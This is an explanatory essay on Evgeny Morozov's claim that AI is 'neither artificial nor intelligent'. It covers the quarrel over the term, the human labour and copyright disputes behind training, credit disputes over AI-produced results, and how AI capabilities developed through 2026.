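# Evgeny Morozov's 2023 essay calling AI "neither artificial nor intelligent"

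## The essay, the phrase and the proposal to drop the term "artificial intelligence"

In an opinion piece for the British newspaper the Guardian on 30 March 2023, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov called artificial intelligence (AI) "neither artificial nor intelligent". Morozov argued that both words in the name are wrong and proposed that people stop using it. People still use the name. AI systems have since become far more capable, which bears on the word "intelligent", and in September 2026 the US government tried to replace "artificial" with a grander word. These developments make the proposal easier to test than it was in 2023.

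Morozov, who comes from Belarus, became known for doubting the political promise of the internet. In *The Net Delusion* (2011) he argued that dictators could use the internet for their own ends, and in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) he attacked what he called solutionism, the habit of treating political and social questions as technical problems. He later criticized "AGI-ism", his name for the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and could fix humanity's problems better than anything else could. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

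### An answer to the pause letter

The essay appeared during the boom that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text, images and other material a model learns from are called its training data, and people made most of it.

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter raised the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might one day outnumber and replace people. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

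Morozov wrote his essay, headlined "The problem with artificial intelligence? It's not artificial or intelligent" (Morozov, 2023), in answer to that letter. It was published on Thursday 30 March, and by five o'clock that afternoon Enrico Nardelli of the University of Rome Tor Vergata had posted the link to a mailing list. The link leads to the Guardian's opinion section. Some people call the piece an Observer essay, but the Observer is a Sunday paper.

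This summary of the argument relies on others who discussed the essay, not on the Guardian's text. Morozov argues that today's AI is not artificial, because it rests on human work, and not intelligent, because it lacks what makes human thought intelligent. He then proposes dropping the term.

The proposal to drop the term needs a further premise, because many inaccurate names do no harm. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they had split one. A critic of "artificial intelligence" has to show that the name misleads people in some way that matters, and that another name (or none) would mislead them less. Other writers have done most of the work on that premise.

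### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase is older than the essay. Kate Crawford, who studies the social and political effects of AI, made it the thesis of her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. She explained both halves in an MIT Technology Review interview, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It’s time to talk about power*. AI is "the opposite of artificial", she said, because it comes from the Earth's crust, people's physical labour and everything people make, say and photograph. She said the field's "original sin" on intelligence was to assume that computers are like human brains and will grow up if they are trained like children. In her account, the systems do statistical analysis at scale, with all the problems of the data that go into it.

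Crawford's "not artificial" therefore covers more than Morozov's does in outline, because it includes lithium mines as well as human work. In *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, a review named after her thesis, the media scholars Jansen and Pooley follow her from the mines of Nevada to the industry's carbon emissions and badly paid piece workers. They think her main concern is nevertheless the mystique around the words. People who talk about "the Cloud" do not picture undersea cables. Her book, which keeps "AI" in its title, ends with a call for a "politics of refusal" directed at the concentration of power that AI serves.

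Morozov and Crawford both used the phrase, but this does not show that he took it from her, and by 2026 it was in common use. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, treat it as a point earlier scholars had made and explain what they think it means, which few people who repeat it do. They object to the gap between what ordinary people mean by "intelligence" and what the systems technically are, and they date that gap to the founding of the field, long before language models. They do not regard "artificial intelligence" as a contradiction in terms, or as a phrase that refers to nothing, like "the present King of France".

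### The quarrel over the name

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant application, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon used it to name the subject of a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopaedia, argues that it was a marketing term even then. The applicants wanted to work on programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and machines that improve themselves, and they needed one name for all of it that would appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of communication and control in animals and machines.

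McCarthy later confirmed the second motive. The philosopher David Gunkel quotes him recalling that he invented the term partly "to escape association with cybernetics", because he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

Bender's account of the motives is therefore well supported. The claim that the name was only marketing is harder to defend, because the proposal also contained a substantive conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture let the applicants avoid supporting it or defining its terms. She may be right, but unproved conjectures are normal in research proposals, and this one made the purpose of the work clear.

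Bender's broader objection is that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, and generate text and images. Bender argues that grouping these separate, purpose-built systems together creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything.

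Bender's argument is still largely right for the field as a whole, but it no longer fits chatbots well. A single product now translates, transcribes speech and writes text, which Bender lists separately, and the same underlying model often does all three. Bender attributes the appearance of generality to a trick of labelling, but in chatbots it is a property of the software.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, examine the charge more carefully and distinguish three problems. First, the term's reference is unclear, since a speaker may mean a chatbot, a technique, a data centre or a future machine that nobody has built, and may switch between them without notice. Second, there is no agreement on the conditions a system must meet to count as AI. Third, the things called AI may share no common nature and be grouped together by custom and commerce. They point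 out that none of these problems entails the others.

Terms such as "sport" and "medicine" are useful without agreed boundaries, but Luccioni and LaCroix give an example of the harm that a term as broad as "AI" can do. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that fossil fuel use will rise for some years and that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs that help most with climate modelling, materials science and wildlife monitoring are mainly small predictive ones, while large language models drive the building of data centres. When both are called "AI", the benefits of the small programs can excuse the energy use of the big ones. The case for dropping the term depends on showing this kind of harm, which comes more from the breadth of "AI" than from either "artificial" or "intelligence".

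Gunkel thinks the word "intelligence" is also harmful because it shapes which questions people ask. McCarthy's emphasis on intelligence leads people to ask whether machines can think or whether language models are sentient, questions that many researchers consider a distraction. John Naughton went further in his Observer column *Machine-learning systems are problematic. That’s why tech bosses call them ‘AI’* (Morozov's essay did not appear in that paper). Drawing on George Orwell's essay on political language, Naughton ranks "AI" as the most pernicious of the industry's euphemisms, above "sharing" for leaving a trail of data and "consent" for agreeing to terms or going without. He thinks the honest name is machine learning, and that companies say "AI" to present opaque and error-prone software as part of a romantic quest.

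LaCroix and colleagues call this mechanism "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker uses a familiar word to which specialists have given a narrow technical sense, lets the audience hear the familiar sense, and falls back on the technical one when challenged. One of their examples is "hallucination", which ordinarily means a vivid experience of something that is not there, but in AI means a false or made-up output. Another is "agent". The public understands an agent as something that has goals and can bear responsibility, while an engineer may use the word for little more than a loop in which a model generates text, calls on other software and repeats until a condition stops it. LaCroix and colleagues add that ambiguous words, mixed audiences and rewards for excitement can produce glosslighting even when nobody intends to deceive.

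If this diagnosis is right, dropping one term is unlikely to fix the problem. LaCroix and colleagues find the same double meaning in "reasoning", "introspection", "alignment" and "language model". Naughton's "machine learning" has it too, because "learning", like "intelligence", ordinarily describes something human.

The writer Ted Chiang has recommended "applied statistics" as a replacement. Stefano Quintarelli coined SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", and Bender has encouraged its use. Gunkel objects that neither term fits older AI, which works by explicit rules and symbols, or hybrids of older and newer methods, so each would rename only a recent part of the field. Luccioni and LaCroix add that SALAMI makes the research sound systematic. Gunkel would rather return to "cybernetics", the word McCarthy was avoiding. A thermostat keeps a room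 at the right temperature with no concept of temperature, and cybernetics can describe what it does without asking whether it thinks. The same approach would cover a chatbot's conversation.

"Cybernetics" is the best of these suggestions, because it is broad enough and does not imply anything about minds. But it is unlikely to end the questions Gunkel wants to silence. People ask whether a chatbot understands them because it answers in fluent sentences, and they would probably keep asking whatever the technology was called.

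### What a new name would change

The field has already done without its name for long periods. After critical official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973, funders cut their support and "AI" went out of fashion. Bender recounts that research on practical problems such as speech and text continued through these "AI winters", often without the label. The research therefore did not depend on the name, but the winters are weaker evidence about whether funding did, since funders withdrew because the results disappointed them.

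A more direct trial of dropping the term began in September 2026, from the opposite political direction. *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Morozov objects to the same adjective, but because it hides the people behind the machine. On 29 September, the date of The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on social media, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior".

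Very little else changed. Stanciuc explains that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. It does not depend on whether a system is intelligent or what it is called. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. That could matter much more than the new name, because a definition determines which systems a law covers.

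Official usage has been inconsistent. By early December officials were mostly complying, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms side by side on government websites. The State Department presents one programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then writes "AI" four times further down the page. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. On 13 November, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether the failure might involve AI. The secretary began the reply by correcting "AI" to "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). In the Irish Times, Linehan (2026) argues that such campaigns always matter less than how people choose to speak (*Donald Trump’s rebranding of AI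 is doomed from the start*).

Ten weeks under a divisive president is a poor test of whether a name can change slowly through persuasion, the only method available to a newspaper columnist. But the episode does show a risk in the proposal. If the old term loses its standing, somebody will supply another, and the people best placed to do so have products to sell. Stanciuc lists six technology executives whose signatures appear with Trump's on a page of the order that he posted, among them Huang and the heads of Google and Meta. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reads the change as an attempt to escape the bad reputation of "AI". In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, a professor of marketing, saw a real fear at the White House that the backlash against AI and data centres would stifle growth. If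 the term "AI" now makes the public suspicious, critics of the industry have some reason to keep it.

People who want to drop the term would also have to agree on what is wrong with it. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argues that the shared language already stresses intelligence far too much and artifice far too little. Litt therefore agrees with Morozov's objection to the word "intelligence" but disagrees with his objection to "artificial".

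Writers can achieve part of what Morozov wants without a new name by saying which system they mean, such as a language model, a program that screens job applicants or a weather model. In Huang's case, that would be enough to separate the programs that help the climate from the ones that fill the data centres. Legislators have less room because a statute needs some general term, but a law can stipulate what that term covers. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore go too far in concluding that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail if the word picks out no unified class of technologies. Their comparison of such laws does show where the choice of words has consequences. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human cognitive functions, while the European Union and the United States emphasise autonomy and the production of predictions and decisions. A court applying the first kind of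 definition might well have to rule on whether a program imitates human thought, a question that a court applying the second kind could avoid whatever the act was called.

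## The claim that AI is not artificial

The argument that AI is not artificial starts from its dependence on the people who made the training data. They wrote the books and articles, drew the pictures, posted the code that coding assistants imitate, and corrected one another's mistakes on forums. On this view, a model's abilities are other people's abilities, gathered and recombined, and the name "artificial intelligence" encourages the public to credit the machine. AI companies find this harder to answer than Crawford's point about minerals, because most of the writers were not paid, while mining companies are paid for their lithium.

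### Where the human work enters

A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a word in a stretch of text, and software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion fragments. No company could commission that much writing, so companies took text that people had put online and, in some cases, pirated copies.

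The piracy led to the best-known payment to authors. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by writers. According to court papers, the settlement covered roughly 500,000 books. That is about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, and authors often have to share that with their publishers. In the same week Anthropic announced a funding round that valued the company at $183 billion.

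In June 2025, before the settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Anthropic therefore owed nothing for the training, and the settlement was not back pay for it. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them as a library, but an author whose book Anthropic had bought, scanned and trained on had no claim. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. He still ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not produced evidence of that harm.

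European courts have come closer to Morozov's point, because they have had to decide whether a model still contains the human work it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that an image model that stores no copies of the photographs it learned from is not itself an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and it treated these as copies. The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a model retains a few works almost word for word and most only as a faint influence on its parameters, and copyright law addresses memorised text much more fully than faint influence.

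After this training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. To fix that, companies hire people to write good answers for the model to copy, then to rank several of the model's own answers from best to worst. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the first is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for which they used about 40 contractors. The model trained on the contractors' work had 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, but people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many (175 billion).

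Pay for this kind of work varies enormously. Time magazine reported in January 2023, ten weeks before Morozov's essay, that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. In September 2025 the Guardian reported starting pay of $16 an hour for contract workers who rate answers from Google's AI. A month later Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train models, said it had more than 30,000 of them, paid them over $85 an hour on average, and paid out more than $1.5 million a day in total. Those figures imply roughly 18,000 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per person, so most of them must do this work only occasionally.

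Mercor's specialists include doctors, lawyers and bankers. They write tasks from their own fields, often with a list of points that a good answer must contain, and software scores the model's attempts against the list. The badly paid, invisible workers whom critics described in 2023 still exist, but well-paid professionals now do some of the human work behind AI by teaching models to do parts of their jobs.

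### Whether "artificial" is the wrong word

"Artificial" ordinarily means "made by people", so the human labour behind AI is a reason to call it artificial, not a reason to deny it. Somebody wove and dyed the silk in artificial flowers, and labourers built the dam that holds an artificial lake. The claim that AI is not artificial is true only if "artificial" means "produced by machines without people", and few engineers use the word that way.

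A defender can give up the word "artificial" and still complain that AI's abilities come largely from people whom the companies neither credited nor paid, and who own no share of the product. This complaint does not depend on how "artificial" is defined, but each part of it still needs an argument, because relying on other people's work does not by itself create a debt. A doctor, for example, owes no royalties to the people who wrote medical textbooks. AI differs in scale and competition, because a single company can learn from every textbook and then sell the result to the people who would have bought them, which was Chhabria's worry. Giving credit is less expensive than paying and harder to refuse, but a model blends so many sources that most of its sentences cannot be traced to identifiable people. Morozov later turned to the question of ownership.

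The argument is weakest where it blames the name "artificial intelligence" for hiding the people behind the technology. People also rarely think about who made their shirts and telephones, and nobody blames the words "shirt" and "telephone" for that. The public has learned far more about the people behind AI from lawsuits and reporting than it would from a better name.

### Training with fewer human examples

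The argument from dependence was simplest in early 2023, when chatbots learned mainly from human writing and human ratings. Companies have since made heavy use of trial and error on problems whose answers software can check. DeepSeek published a clear description of this method in January 2025, with a model called R1-Zero. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem without being shown how to solve it. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the task is to write code. The training software then adjusts the model to make the reasoning in the better attempts more likely and the reasoning in the worse ones less likely. During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 71%, and the model developed habits such as rechecking earlier steps.

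R1-Zero still relied on a good deal of human input. It started from DeepSeek's V3 model, which was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. People wrote the problems, supplied the answers and decided what would count as correct. R1-Zero also wrote in a barely readable mixture of languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples to train R1, the version it released as its main product.

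People no longer supply the solution, and that weakens the claim. If a model arrives at a method that nobody demonstrated to it, calling the method somebody else's ability is a stretch. The human contribution has fallen much further in the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, started from the rules and played against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had studied human games and defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Language models cannot easily do the same, because a model that began from random numbers would practically never produce a correct proof, and the software would have no success to reinforce. Human text gets the model to the point where trial and error can work.

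Models can also write training data for other models. A developer gives a strong model a seed, such as a textbook page or a piece of code, and asks it to produce exercises, explanations or dialogues. Software or another model filters out the bad ones, and the developer trains a new model on the rest. For Phi-4, released in December 2024, Microsoft used this method to build about 50 kinds of dataset, totaling about 400 billion word fragments (tokens), from seeds that included web pages, books and code. Phi-4 outscored its teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

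Here the human text contributes indirectly, through the seeds and the teacher model's training data, but it still matters. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2024, trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output, and found that the models first lost the rarer parts of the original material and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers can avoid this by keeping the original human text and adding the machine-written text to it. That result supports the claim that AI depends on people, but it also suggests that companies can keep reusing old human text while machines write much of the new material, which is bad news for writers who hope to be paid.

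### Disputes over credit

It is often possible to identify the people whose work a research result builds on, whereas nobody can tell which forum posts contributed to a chatbot's soup recipe. AI companies have begun to encounter some of the people whose research was used.

One example is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. In a statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". They did not name that work or accuse OpenAI of copying it.

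OpenAI can easily repair the omission by adding the citations. It could have happened because a computer can confirm every step of a proof without any information about whose ideas it uses, so the committee needed people who knew the field to help with attribution. It also needed them to judge what the machine had proved, because the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

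A dispute two months earlier involved a human contribution that citations would not normally record. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that a moving fluid under a smooth external force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had settled two of the Millennium Prize problems, and eventually ran about 10,000 agents at once. By then Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked privately on fluid equations for about a year. They also used AI models, and built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. The parties give different accounts of their private conversations. Even a rumour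 of success is useful to a company, which can learn from it which problem justifies running 10,000 agents. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, responded to the dispute by declaring that competition among AI companies could damage the subject.

In biology, the question was whether a customer had done the human work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited Claude with the find, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search. About 950 copies of Claude gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20, from viruses that infect bacteria, has a known enzyme beside a partner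 gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody knows yet what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN in October, according to Recul. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one, but had published none of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team had typed. He did not accuse Anthropic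 of deliberately taking the work, and he said that he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders cannot confirm it because they can see neither Mestre's drafts nor Claude's training data. Coincidence is a reasonable explanation, since two competent searches through the DNA of the same kind of virus may well find the same odd pattern.

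The claim that AI is not artificial does not depend on the private chats, because other people's contributions to the project are visible without them. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Bot Mutiny compared Anthropic's announcement with its technical report and found that the first search ran "without human intervention", but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", which fits the technical report better than the announcement does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

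The AI made a nontrivial contribution. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that something had really changed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data. Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". One argued, in a post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. By that standard, neither Claude nor the Copenhagen team has discovered the system yet.

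Mestre has still decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first, so researchers keep their drafts private until publication. A researcher who drafts in a company's chatbot has to trust what the company says about what happens to the draft, and that company may now be running a laboratory in the same field.

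## The claim that AI is not intelligent

People learn nearly everything they know from other people, and nobody calls them unintelligent for it. AI's dependence on human work therefore does not settle whether AI is intelligent. Morozov's case against that word rests on feeling instead. According to people who replied to the essay, he held that machines have no real sense of history, injury or nostalgia, that they are stuck in a single formal logic, and that they will therefore never be truly intelligent. In steps, the argument runs:

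1. True intelligence includes feeling and a sense of the past, as well as formal reasoning.
2. Today's machines have only the formal reasoning.
3. No future machine will have anything more.
4. So no machine will ever be truly intelligent.

A chatbot of early 2023 fits much of this description. It had information about loss, so it could date the fall of Constantinople and describe an exile's homesickness. But it had no childhood to miss and no body to injure, and it began each conversation with no memory of the last one.

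The remark about formal logic is weaker. A computer's circuits follow formal rules, but the program running on them doesn't have to reason formally, just as a brain obeys the laws of physics without thinking in equations. Chatbots in 2023 could write a passable sad poem but often failed to multiply two long numbers. Language models were slow to acquire strict logic. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reports that Meta published a paper in May 2026 claiming to have translated 26 textbooks into computer-checkable proofs, but that the translations were full of errors.

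The rest of the argument depends on what "intelligent" means. Many people use the word for the ability to solve new problems. Morozov seems to use it for thought that includes feeling and lived experience, which makes his premise that intelligence includes feeling true by definition. If intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, the premise needs evidence that feeling helps to solve them. There is some evidence of this in humans. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain injuries had blunted their emotions but left their intelligence test scores intact, and who then made disastrous decisions about work and money. Machines might have turned out to need something like emotion too.

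### Two Guardian readers and the AI effect

Two Guardian readers objected to the essay in letters. Daragh Thomas said the argument overlooks how fast AI changes. Edward Hibbert said sceptics raise the standard after each success.

Thomas was right about the speed. Less than four months after Meta's faulty textbooks, AI agents at Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of checkable code. The job took 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By 9 November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. But fast progress in mathematics is not progress towards nostalgia, so Thomas's objection is much stronger against someone who thinks that AI cannot solve problems than against someone who thinks that it cannot feel. (Morozov himself, in 2024, gave the name "futilitarians" to critics who had explained why AI would never succeed.)

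Hibbert described what researchers call the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, starts from Crawford's version of "neither artificial nor intelligent" and treats it as typical of critical writing about AI. Krašovec also quotes an older complaint from the historian Pamela McCorduck that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking.

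Krašovec explains the habit with a theory of awareness by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. In this theory, awareness is a simplified model that the brain makes of its own attention, mainly to predict how the person and others will behave. The model leaves out the physical computation, so a person's own intelligence feels like an immaterial presence inside the head. People therefore find it hard to imagine intelligence without awareness.

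People attribute awareness to almost anything, including puppets, and enjoy doing so as long as they know it is a game. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules, had the same appeal, and some users became attached to it. In Krašovec's account, a machine that behaves intelligently spoils the game. Its users intuitively believe that anything intelligent must be aware, but they are sure that the machine is not. They resolve the contradiction by deciding that it was never intelligent.

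Krašovec offers no experiment to support this appealing explanation, and one of its consequences looks wrong. Krašovec thinks people have become less willing to credit machines with minds as the machines have improved, and points to the ridicule of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. But in a 2024 survey of 300 Americans, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two-thirds attributed at least some capacity for conscious experience to ChatGPT. The AI effect may be more common among critics of AI than among its users.

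### What critics said about AlphaGo

Krašovec's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Shortly before the match, computer scientists thought such a victory was at least ten years away. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and good players seemed to rely on something like artistic intuition.

After the match, critics described Go differently. James Bridle, writing in the Guardian two weeks before Morozov, grouped Go with chess in a "narrow domain of puzzles" and contrasted that domain with imagination and creativity. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri stressed that Go has fixed rules and a closed environment. Crawford explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale", the product of playing far more games than any person could. Meredith Broussard said AlphaGo was not intelligent because it "has no consciousness".

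Krašovec accepts Crawford's description of the program but denies that it settles whether the program is intelligent. Billions of neurons fired in Lee's brain during the match, but nobody concludes that his play was merely chemistry. A physical process can be intelligent, so a critic has to explain why the program's is not. Krašovec also argues, against Broussard, that a lack of self-awareness implies a lack of intelligence only if intelligence requires self-awareness, which is the point in dispute.

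Both replies are sound. The charge of moving the line is weaker, because the people who said before 2016 that Go required intuition are not the people whom Krašovec quotes dismissing it afterwards, so the quotations don't show any one critic moving the line. A victory at Go could also never have met Broussard's standard, which is consciousness.

Krašovec defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that are based on sensing an environment and effective in it. Systems that learn from data meet this definition, with the data as their environment, but older programs don't, because they applied rules that programmers had written. Those older programs include many of the ones McCorduck was defending against critics, so Krašovec's definition puts him in agreement with those critics about early AI.

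He also considers the AI effect an ethical failing, and compares it to past denials of intelligence in animals, women and people who were not white. This comparison is hard to reconcile with his view that AI obviously has no self-awareness. Denying women's intelligence was wrong largely because it harmed women, and it is unclear whom a critic harms by underrating a program that experiences nothing. He is also suspicious of demands that AI systems explain themselves, which he sees as attempts at control. But a bank's customer has good reason to want to know why software refused them a loan, however intelligent the software is.

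### A critic who named feeling from the start

Morozov can fairly answer Hibbert that a critic who says at the outset that intelligence requires feeling has not changed the standard when a machine wins at Go or proves a theorem, since neither was the test. This standard is older than the field of AI. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Alan Turing replied in 1950 that, on this view, the only way to be certain that a machine thinks is to be the machine. Turing added that the same is true of other people, and that we politely assume they think.

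The answer also refutes Krašovec's point about logic. If feeling is part of what someone means by "intelligence", a machine without feeling is not intelligent in that sense, and the argument needs no further premise.

Morozov's position is consistent, but it means that "AI is not intelligent" is not a claim about which problems AI can solve or whose job it can do. Most newspaper readers will take it as one. A reader who concluded in March 2023 that AI would remain incompetent would have been badly misled, even if Morozov meant only that it would never have feelings such as homesickness.

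### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest tests of whether AI can solve new problems. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, with answers that software can check. Tier 4 is its hardest level. Models may run code and search the web. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* treats this as fair because the problems are not public and the rules allow looking up papers. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier.

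Leaked answers cannot explain most of the rise in these figures. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had. The gap could be chance with so few problems, but cheating would produce the opposite pattern. Anthropic, which has no such access, reached 87.8% with Claude Fable 5.1.

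ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday quick-wittedness. It puts a model into small interactive games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Astra's result depended heavily on the software around it. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model. OpenAI reported 99.9% with its own set-up, which changes two settings. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

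Somebody already knew the answers to all of these problems, but nobody knew that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false until Cook (2026) reported it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any way of setting *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting can take 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a billion for 30 variables. Researchers had found faster methods, but in the worst case each added variable still multiplied their running time by some fixed factor. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this, and researchers had relied on it to show that many other problems are hard.

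OpenAI published a refutation by its AI on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another a day later. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder. Software has checked the proof. The hosting site labels the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts". The paper has 92 references, so the model drew on earlier work.

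The discovery will not make computers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. This limitation hardly matters when judging the discovery as evidence of intelligence, because the question was what is possible in principle, and experts had failed to answer it for more than two decades.

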